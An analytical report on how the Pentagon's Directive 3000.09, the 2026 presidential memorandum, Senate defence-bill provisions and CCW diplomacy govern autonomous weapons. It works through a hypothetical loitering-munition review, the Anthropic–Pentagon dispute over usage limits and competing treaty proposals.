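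The Pentagon is trying to speed up some reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days may be enough to read a good test report on a counter-drone gun. But if only refusals need a signed explanation, an official with doubts has a reason to approve the request.

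### Taking a loitering munition through Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to what it calls unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The steps below apply the January 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, to a hypothetical purchase. The US Army wants to buy a loitering munition, like the Altius above the village, that can either wait for an operator to select a target or select one itself.

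The Army first checks whether the directive applies. It does, because the drone is armed and can steer itself. The directive would not apply to an unarmed version, or to a munition that an operator guides manually, for instance with a laser.

Next, the Army classifies the drone by the way it intends to use it, which largely decides whether senior officials will review it.

| Intended use | Category | Senior review? |
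|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each vehicle | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone selects vehicles and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The drone selects vehicles and nobody intervenes | Autonomous | Yes |
| The drone can switch between operator selection and its own | Autonomous | Yes |
| The drone selects incoming drones to defend a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

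The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the easiest to stretch. It covers only weapons without any mode in which "they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The Army could therefore argue that its drone needs no senior review, even if the autonomous software is on board, because the Army doesn't intend to use that mode.

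To guard against this, the directive requires officials to document the reason for an exemption before development and again before fielding. It also bars commanders from later using or modifying the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. A legislator who hears that a weapon is "only semi-autonomous" can ask for the documented reason for its exemption.

The defensive exemption in the last row also covers guns such as the Phalanx, which have little time to protect a ship's crew. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, though the reasons for skipping the review are weaker when there is no crew aboard to protect. Both exemptions apply only to "materiel targets", but that term probably includes aircraft with people inside. A Patriot battery would apparently qualify, even though Patriots shot down friendly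 aircraft in 2003.

#### The two senior reviews

The Army intends to let its drone select vehicles over a road, so it needs approval twice. Before formal development, the drone goes to the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that:

- the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
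- the drone will finish its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator;
- the design and the planned use account for risks to people and things that aren't targets;
- the Army has a plan for realistic tests;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The Army then tests the drone in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the officials have to decide what is acceptable. Their decision determines how many trials the Army needs.

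The definition of an unintended engagement is also ambiguous. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If the Army's drone attacks a civilian lorry when its commander wanted only tanks, that clearly counts. The Kabul strike is harder to classify, because the commander did intend to hit Zemari Ahmadi's car but was wrong about what it was. A test programme that counted only attacks the operator did not intend would miss such mistakes.

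Before the Army can field the drone, three officials review results instead of plans. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering in this review. Tests must have shown that trained people can use the drone with appropriate judgement and that its software can be changed quickly to correct unintended behaviour. The Army also needs a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use.

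A weapon tried out in combat still needs this second review. The directive defines fielding as putting any weapon, including a prototype, into operational use, however the military bought it. If the Army sends ten experimental drones to a war to see how they perform, it is fielding them.

#### The waiver and later changes

In cases of urgent military need, one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. With a waiver, the Army must still test the drone, complete a legal review and allow for appropriate human judgment, but the officials who would normally verify that it has done these things might not do so.

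Once the drone is in service, any change to its software requires tests to check that critical safety features still work. A new senior review is needed only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, target types or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Adding pick-ups to the drone's targets or moving it from a desert to a city would probably require a new review, but teaching it to recognise a new inflatable tank probably wouldn't. Cases in between depend on the meaning of "substantially differ", which the directive does not define.

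### Judgement without approval of each attack

If everyone signs, the Army may let the drone search the road and attack without asking anyone. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires broader human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, but not manual control. A commander who chooses the road, the target type and the time limit may therefore satisfy it. The service also notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often say it does.

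The vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 American diplomats said at the United Nations that the right level of judgement varies with the setting, according to Just Security. This is sensible, since a ship's gun and a drone over a road need different supervision. But the directive doesn't say how accurate a weapon must be to justify a given reduction in supervision. Two panels of officials could read the same test report and both follow the rules, even if one required approval of each target and the other didn't.

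Outsiders can hardly check how officials use this discretion. In 2023 the Pentagon wouldn't discuss its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no official denial.

The defence secretary must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and notify Congress of waivers. A committee that receives these reports could ask what error rate officials accepted in each approval, and for which places.

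Some evidence suggests that officials don't always follow their own rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, and officials on four said their requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

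The ten projects included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as target recognition, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't measure compliance with the directive. But monitoring is a condition for fielding any weapon that needs senior review, and a project team that doesn't know who will do the monitoring isn't ready for that review.

### What changed in 2026

A new chapter on the future of targeting in the April revision of American targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, but the revision doesn't approve any weapon. Under the 2023 directive, an AI that starts attacks under a supervisor who can stop them would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need senior review unless an exemption applied.

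According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the document also cautions that the military must avoid relying too much on AI output "without human oversight", and that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it doesn't supply. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

#### The order to update the directive

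On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directed the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. One reason it gives for adopting AI is that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The memorandum doesn't specify how much human judgement weapons should allow, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed".

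If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly, it would have trouble approving a drone that searches for targets after the enemy has jammed its link, since nobody could monitor or correct it. Under a looser reading, it would be enough for people to monitor the results and correct the software before the next launch. The Pentagon's choice between these readings may matter more than any change to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

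No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide, but it's worth checking the Pentagon's directives website before relying on it.

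Critics disagree about what the update should fix. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how it would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis. He also worried that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases as a result.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. If a program picks a target and sends the nearest drone to destroy it, the program has made the decision that the directive is supposed to regulate. The change would close a gap that will grow as armies connect more drones to shared software. But it wouldn't have covered the Minab strike, because people approved that target list, and the proposed definition still covers only software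 that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a command to speed up the adoption of drones and other robots across the armed forces. It should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

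The project's leaders have promised that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" will decide which systems they buy in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat performance is better evidence than a manufacturer's claims, but only if someone inspects the strikes and counts the civilians harmed. Otherwise, a drone that attacks every lorry it sees could be rated the best. Combat use also counts as fielding, so autonomous drones outside the exemptions need senior approval before they can be evaluated this way, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

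#### The Senate committee's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June, would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and codify the review process. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the systems would have to include:

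- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene in an attack or end it;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

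The committee didn't propose banning autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the listed features could restrict weapons more than the directive does. A supervisor can't step in when a weapon has no working link. If the law required that ability throughout an attack, rather than only requiring designers to include a stop function, the force couldn't launch the drone to search a jammed road unsupervised.

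If the draft became law, a defence secretary couldn't rewrite it alone, which is its main advantage. The records of target selection would also help investigators see why a machine chose a target. But the office that would judge the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and a testing requirement does little if too few people can carry out the tests.

The bill still had several stages to pass after the committee approved it, and the House and Senate usually change such provisions when they agree on a final text. The draft also calls for a robotics and autonomous systems command, and in its November memo the Pentagon still treated legislation for its own command as uncertain. That suggests the bill wasn't yet law at the end of November, but anyone relying on the human-judgment provisions should check the final act.

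### Can a supplier set conditions?

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits Anthropic wanted on the Pentagon's use of its language model, Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon uses the company's tools on classified networks, including for operations in Iran, according to NDTV. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

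After Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which restricts a company's defence business. Anthropic went to court, and in the spring a federal judge in California suspended measures against the company, while an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related one. Both decisions were interim, and later rulings or a settlement may have changed the position. The court records are the place to check for updates.

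Better test results could answer the argument about reliability, but not the view that people should make the final decision however reliable the software becomes. Much of the dispute is also about who judges reliability. The Pentagon's own directive gives that job to its officials, so it could accept that Claude is unreliable and still object to the condition.

NSPM-11 supports the government's position on that point. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year.

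The ban on unapproved changes should help weapons reviewers, since a supplier that quietly replaced a model would invalidate the old test results. The ban on preventing use plainly covers a remote switch that would shut the software down in the middle of a war. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model trained to refuse some requests, or a contract term that forbids a use without making it impossible. A company can still decline to sell its product, though it may lose other government business if officials treat the refusal as part of a pattern.

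The strongest argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and that soldiers may die if a company withdraws a tool they rely on. But a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where its product fails, and forbidding the manufacturer to act on that knowledge would be strange.

Conditions set by suppliers are still a poor substitute for public rules, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that sets none. Reviewers most need suppliers to share their evidence about errors. A contract could require a supplier to hand over its test results and report new faults at once, while leaving the decision on use to officials whom Congress can question.

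### Britain and Ukraine

Britain is bound by Article 36, and its military lawyers review new weapons. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American standard, the involvement required depends on the situation, and the policy doesn't clearly require a person to choose every target. British practice has sometimes been stricter, as with Brimstone's laser seeker.

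Britain's stricter practice may be changing. By June 2026 the Financial Times had reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a one-line summary in a Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. The summary is weak evidence and describes only a possibility. If it is right, Britain might be able to give up its stricter practice without changing the wording of its 2022 policy. Members of Parliament could ask ministers whether limits set before launch can count as "context-appropriate" involvement when nobody will approve the attacks.

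Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, whereas the American directive allows it if the right officials have approved it beforehand. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small drone in this war takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. The Ukrainian rule therefore protects a decision that units already make, but it also limits how many drones they can use at once.

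Ukraine is also a party to the 1977 protocol, and its war shows how hard it is to apply Article 36 to software. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drones. If, to use invented numbers, 50 of those types had software that recognises targets, and developers updated the software on each type every month, reviewing every version would take 600 legal reviews a year.

Russia has the same obligation under Article 36, but CSIS reports that Russia keeps improving the V2U, its most autonomous drone, without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries accept. If the V2U proves effective, Ukraine will find it harder to keep its own restriction, especially when jamming stops Ukrainian commanders from approving attacks.

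## Compare the international rules on offer

Ukraine would find its restriction easier to keep if Russia had to keep one too. An international rule could bind both countries, but states disagree about whether they need new law, partly because they draw different conclusions from the claim that autonomous weapons are precise.

### How one state can block a text

The CCW consists of a short main treaty and several protocols, each about one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which ones. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that agreed to it.

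But the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so a text passes only if nobody objects. A state that does not intend to join a protocol can still stop the other 127 parties from adopting it. The same rule covers smaller steps, including the decision to open negotiations. The 2023 mandate, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), required the experts to adopt even their own report by consensus.

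The consensus rule favours states that are content with existing law, because the law stays the same when talks fail. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organisation's Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule. The rule's defenders reply that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. South Korea made that point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A modest weapons rule that the United States, China and Russia obeyed would indeed cover far more drones than a strict one they ignored, provided that it changed what they do.

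### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The parties to the CCW held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. The 2021 review conference took no step towards binding rules, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked on a draft by their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of his text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). These included 66 CCW parties, just over half of all parties to the convention. The group adopted its final report on 4 September.

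To get there, the chair had to drop much of what would have helped a weapons reviewer. Brazil complained that the final text, unlike every earlier version, did not require autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after a system is modified. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for people to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. The chair also dropped the December 2025 draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

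In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations had objected that terms such as "predictable" had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. That may be true, but the provisions using those terms came closest to calling for error rates. Without them, the agreed elements call for a state to keep "control and human judgment" over its weapons, but set no standard for how well the weapons must work.

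One surviving point is stricter than American policy. Before the group adopted its characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, the chair said for the record that it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected wordings based on purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The Pentagon's directive classifies systems by intended use, so a drone it treats as semi-autonomous may count as autonomous under the chair's reading. But the elements aren't binding, so the Pentagon doesn't have to change its classification.

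### Those who think existing law is enough

The United States makes three arguments in every session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It argues that humanitarian law already demands human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards of control would handicap a force whose enemies face no such limits, and that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, from the lawyers who review it to the commander who uses it. Precision supports the American case because a rule against autonomy might prevent some of the humanitarian benefits described in the 2018 paper.

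American diplomats add that no single threshold suits every weapon. This is a good objection to a rule that a person must approve every attack, because such a rule would make the ship's anti-missile gun unusable. It is much weaker against rules that vary with the target and the place, which most supporters of a treaty propose. The argument about unconstrained enemies is also an odd objection to a treaty, because a treaty could constrain those enemies too. For the argument to work, the United States has to add that they would refuse to join or would cheat. Cheating is quite plausible with software, because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the attack.

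Russia's argument relies more directly on precision. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce the harm from their use. It accepts that people must control the weapons, but wants each state to decide how. If precision is the reason for having no new rule, someone should have to demonstrate it, but Russia's position leaves both the control and the evidence to the state that fields the weapon. The Molniya that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia gives reason to doubt that arrangement.

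Israel's delegate told the meeting that the CCW was the right forum and that the agreed elements shouldn't prejudge what comes next. In earlier rounds, Israeli diplomats had argued that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than human soldiers, and had warned against hasty decisions. So Israel uses precision mainly as a reason to wait, because a ban might exclude the more lawful option.

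Other states share parts of this view, though not all of them oppose a treaty. India wants more time and doesn't want to stigmatise the technology. Turkey went further and told the experts that their work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

### China's narrow ban

China supports a ban in principle, but its own papers define the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 position paper for the expert group, it gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

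1. They carry a lethal payload.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point during the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and may develop beyond what people expect.

A 2022 Chinese working paper used much the same list to describe the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that it said states should prohibit. "Acceptable" ones stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

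If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any military would want. Precision could also exempt a weapon, because the fourth characteristic is killing regardless of the target. A drone that could tell tanks from buses would therefore fall outside the ban. The Altius searching for armoured vehicles would be exempt for that reason alone, even if nobody could call it back. China could thus call for a prohibition and still build almost any weapon it is likely to need.

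In September 2026 China said only that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. It didn't say whether the rules should be binding.

### Those who want prohibitions and limits

Most supporters of a treaty, among them Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross has the most developed version. It would prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, and it would restrict the others, above all by limiting them to targets that are military by nature.

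Precision matters in this scheme, though less than its advocates want. Good target recognition helps to show that a weapon's effects are foreseeable, but a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee is prohibited however small its CEP. Once a weapon is in a prohibited class, no test result can remove it.

The ban on targeting people shows this most clearly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC wants the prohibition because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't put wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also warns that police forces might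 adopt these weapons and that armed groups and criminals might get hold of them.

The first reason would weaken if a machine ever learned to recognize a surrender as well as a soldier does. Better recognition wouldn't weaken the other two and might strengthen them, because a government that wants to hunt down its opponents has more use for a weapon that finds the right person than for one that hits bystanders.

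Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit weapons that people can't meaningfully control. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called the targeting of people by machines a "moral red line" in a joint appeal in August. Al-Monitor (2026) reported at the time that experts knew of no confirmed case of fully autonomous weapons directly targeting people. If New Scientist's account is right, the quadcopter test near Bakhmut in 2024 seems to be such a case, and the line may already have been crossed.

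### What the disputed phrases require

Much of the diplomacy has been about a few words.

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many states | Human control over the use of force, to a degree that its users dispute |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Experts' draft, December 2025 | Judgement and control that vary with the situation, with a list of measures |
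| Control and human judgment | Experts' final report, September 2026 | Much the same, with fewer measures |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States policy | Weapons that let people exercise judgement, at a level that officials decide |
| Good faith human judgement and care | American proposal, March 2026 | Honest and careful judgement, with no mention of control |

None of these phrases clearly requires a person to approve each attack. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) lists what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" should involve: a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area, time and the number of attacks, no significant change to the mission without a person's involvement, and a way to deactivate the weapon or make it self-destruct. A commander could arrange all of this before launch and then lose contact with the drone. Italy says that under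 the final text people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow Wood's thermostat.

The main difference between the American wording and the others is therefore the word "control", not approval. A commander can finish exercising judgement at launch, whereas control suggests that the weapon's effects stay within the limits she set. The United States refused the term "human control" in March, according to the Lieber Institute, but accepted "control and human judgment" in September. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but told the group that it could accept the new word order because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

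The Lieber Institute's article overstates how strict the American standard is. It reports that the directive requires commanders and operators to keep the ability to intervene and override, but the directive doesn't require this for every weapon. A diplomat who relied on the article would think the two sides are closer than they are.

#### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames much of the deadlock on the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others would be satisfied if an engineer had written part of the targeting software years earlier. He also thinks the phrase is too passive, because a force can install a stop button and a chain of command without anyone having to pay attention. He proposes "mindful" human control, in which the user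 is present, undistracted and aware of her own biases.

His second complaint is stronger, given the evidence on automation bias, but "mindful" would be at least as hard to apply. Outside observers can't check a drone operator's state of mind. A rule that makes mindful decisions "impossible to rush" would also rule out a sailor's decision when she has ten seconds to stop a missile, unless being mindful when she switched the gun on is enough. His most useful suggestion is an interface that makes users check other sources for civilians before they can approve an attack. States could require this whether or not the rule used the word "mindful".

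Defenders of "meaningful" can say that the word was always meant to be defined further. The British organisation Article 36, which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, accepted that "appropriate" or "effective" would raise the same question of what control has to include. Stop Killer Robots has since answered part of that question. It says people must adequately understand what the system will do where they use it, which depends on the system being predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The law of war already uses open terms, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, and lawyers still use them to condemn attacks.

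That defence is sound for a treaty, because practice and courts can settle what a vague word means over time. It is less convincing for a non-binding text, which no court is likely to interpret. Vagueness also doesn't explain the deadlock as well as Holland Michel thinks, because states that don't want binding rules would resist them whatever adjective the text used.

### One drone under three rules

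Suppose the Altius above the village belongs to a state that must follow one of three rules. The first is existing law alone. The second adds the Red Cross's ban on targeting people. The third is the full Red Cross package, which also limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and requires that people can foresee and limit the effects.

| Use of the drone | Existing law alone | With a ban on targeting people | Full Red Cross package |
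|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a tank that the operator chose, after the link fails | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Searches one watched stretch of road for a tank, for ten minutes, with one attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Searches the same stretch for pick-ups that fighters have taken over | Depends on the error rate | Depends on the error rate | Forbidden |
| Searches a trench for soldiers, with no civilians for miles | Depends on whether it recognises surrender and wounds | Forbidden | Forbidden |
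| Searches the whole district for an afternoon, among traffic | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |

("Allowed" assumes that the commander has met the usual duties of proportionality and precaution.)

All three rules permit the first two uses, including steering a drone onto a target that a person has picked, which has the best evidence behind it. A government that opposes a treaty because it needs drones that survive jamming could therefore still use them this way under the Red Cross's proposal. The rules also largely agree about the last use, where the commander can't foresee what the drone will meet.

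They differ over the pick-ups and the trench, where precision matters under existing law. A manufacturer who could show a tiny error rate against pick-ups on that road would have an argument for letting the drone choose. Under the full package, that error rate would be irrelevant. The package rules out some lawful and accurate attacks in exchange for a rule that doesn't depend on test results. That seems fair while the results come mostly from manufacturers, but it will seem less so if independent trials show that software can choose targets accurately enough.

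The force could still attack the pick-ups if an operator chose each one, as British crews did with the laser-guided Brimstone. But the treaty would have to permit this clearly. Under the chair's reading, a drone that can choose its own targets is an autonomous weapon. If the treaty also restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, it could forbid the Altius to strike a pick-up even when a person had chosen it. Drafters could avoid this by applying the limit only to attacks in which the machine chooses the target.

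The ban on targeting people also has an awkward gap, because it lets a machine hunt a tank, which usually has a crew of three or four. Anyone who objects on grounds of dignity to machines killing people should find this no better than an attack on soldiers in a trench. The distinction makes more sense on practical grounds, since a tank is rarely a civilian object and remains dangerous until its crew gives up. The mine treaty drew a similar line when it banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The distinction would be hard to apply to motorcycles, since a target profile for a moving motorcycle can hardly leave out the rider.

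### A treaty that already rewards precision

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but it exempts some of these weapons. An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and have electronic mechanisms for both self-destruction and self-deactivation.

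The usual example is the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions. Each one descends slowly while its sensors scan the ground, and if it finds an armoured vehicle, it fires without anyone approving the shot. So a humanitarian treaty that more than 100 states have joined already exempts a weapon because it picks out single targets by itself, and a defender of autonomous weapons can reasonably cite that exemption.

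The precedent is limited, though. The drafters wanted to avoid explosions spread over a wide area and duds that kill civilians years later, and the exemption doesn't deal with misidentification. The submunition must be designed to find a single object, but the clause sets no standard for how often it finds the right one and doesn't say that the object must be military. Existing law still applies to each attack. The shell also searches only a few hectares, for well under a minute, at a place that an artillery crew has just chosen, while a loitering munition may search for hours.

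The exemption is more useful as a model of drafting, because inspectors can count submunitions, weigh them and look for a self-destruct mechanism. They couldn't have verified a claim that the weapon was "precise". The American CBU-105 bomb shows why a rule needs conditions that inspectors can check. It also used sensors to find vehicles, and the United States exported it on the understanding that no more than 1% of its submunitions would fail to explode. The exemption doesn't cover it, because the 40 warheads it releases are too light. After the Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch investigators found unexploded warheads on the ground.

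A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the method by exempting drones with a single warhead, a short maximum search time and reliable self-deactivation. It couldn't set a similar fixed standard for target recognition, because the error rate changes with each software update and each new location.

### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China didn't vote against it but may have abstained. Such resolutions aren't binding, and states that voted for negotiations can still decline to join any resulting agreement.

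The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed that it launch negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent. Around 100 countries supported regulation and would probably have won a majority vote.

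Instead the conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate". They settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, though other reports give the word as "elaborate". The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend its legal form.

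The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate one at once. Both are right, but the change of verb is probably a smaller loss than the limit on the instrument's scope. According to Anews, the instrument is to address how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. States that think existing law is enough can argue that this scope excludes a ban on targeting people, which would go beyond that law. The Red Cross's proposal may then be rejected as outside the mandate before anyone debates it.

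The new mandate gives the experts a second chance to secure the provisions they lost in September. The United States named reviews of modified systems as unfinished work, and France named the technical characteristics of tests. A rule requiring each state to test a system's recognition in the conditions of use, and again after material changes, would fit easily within existing law and do more for civilians than another year of negotiating wording.

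### A treaty outside the CCW

States frustrated by the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can negotiate elsewhere. They negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the CCW after it had failed to produce a ban. The UN General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible forum.

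Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol and lets a majority of the parties call a conference to discuss it. But that conference would probably also adopt its text by consensus, so a single party could still block it.

Without the veto, negotiators could write the full Red Cross package into law and also cover police use of autonomous weapons. The CCW deals with armed conflict, whereas the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the resolution that preceded this year's, affirms that human rights law also applies to these weapons. If precise weapons against people are dangerous partly because of how governments may use them at home, the CCW is too narrow to address that danger.

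The states with the most advanced weapons would stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. Singapore told the September meeting that it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a treaty without those states could hardly be effective. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them out of the CCW. The nuclear ban treaty supports their concern so far, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

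The mine treaty did better. The United States never joined, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades, and the legal trade in them almost stopped. But in 2024 the United States sent some to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. States seem willing to obey a ban that an enemy ignores, but only until they expect to be invaded.

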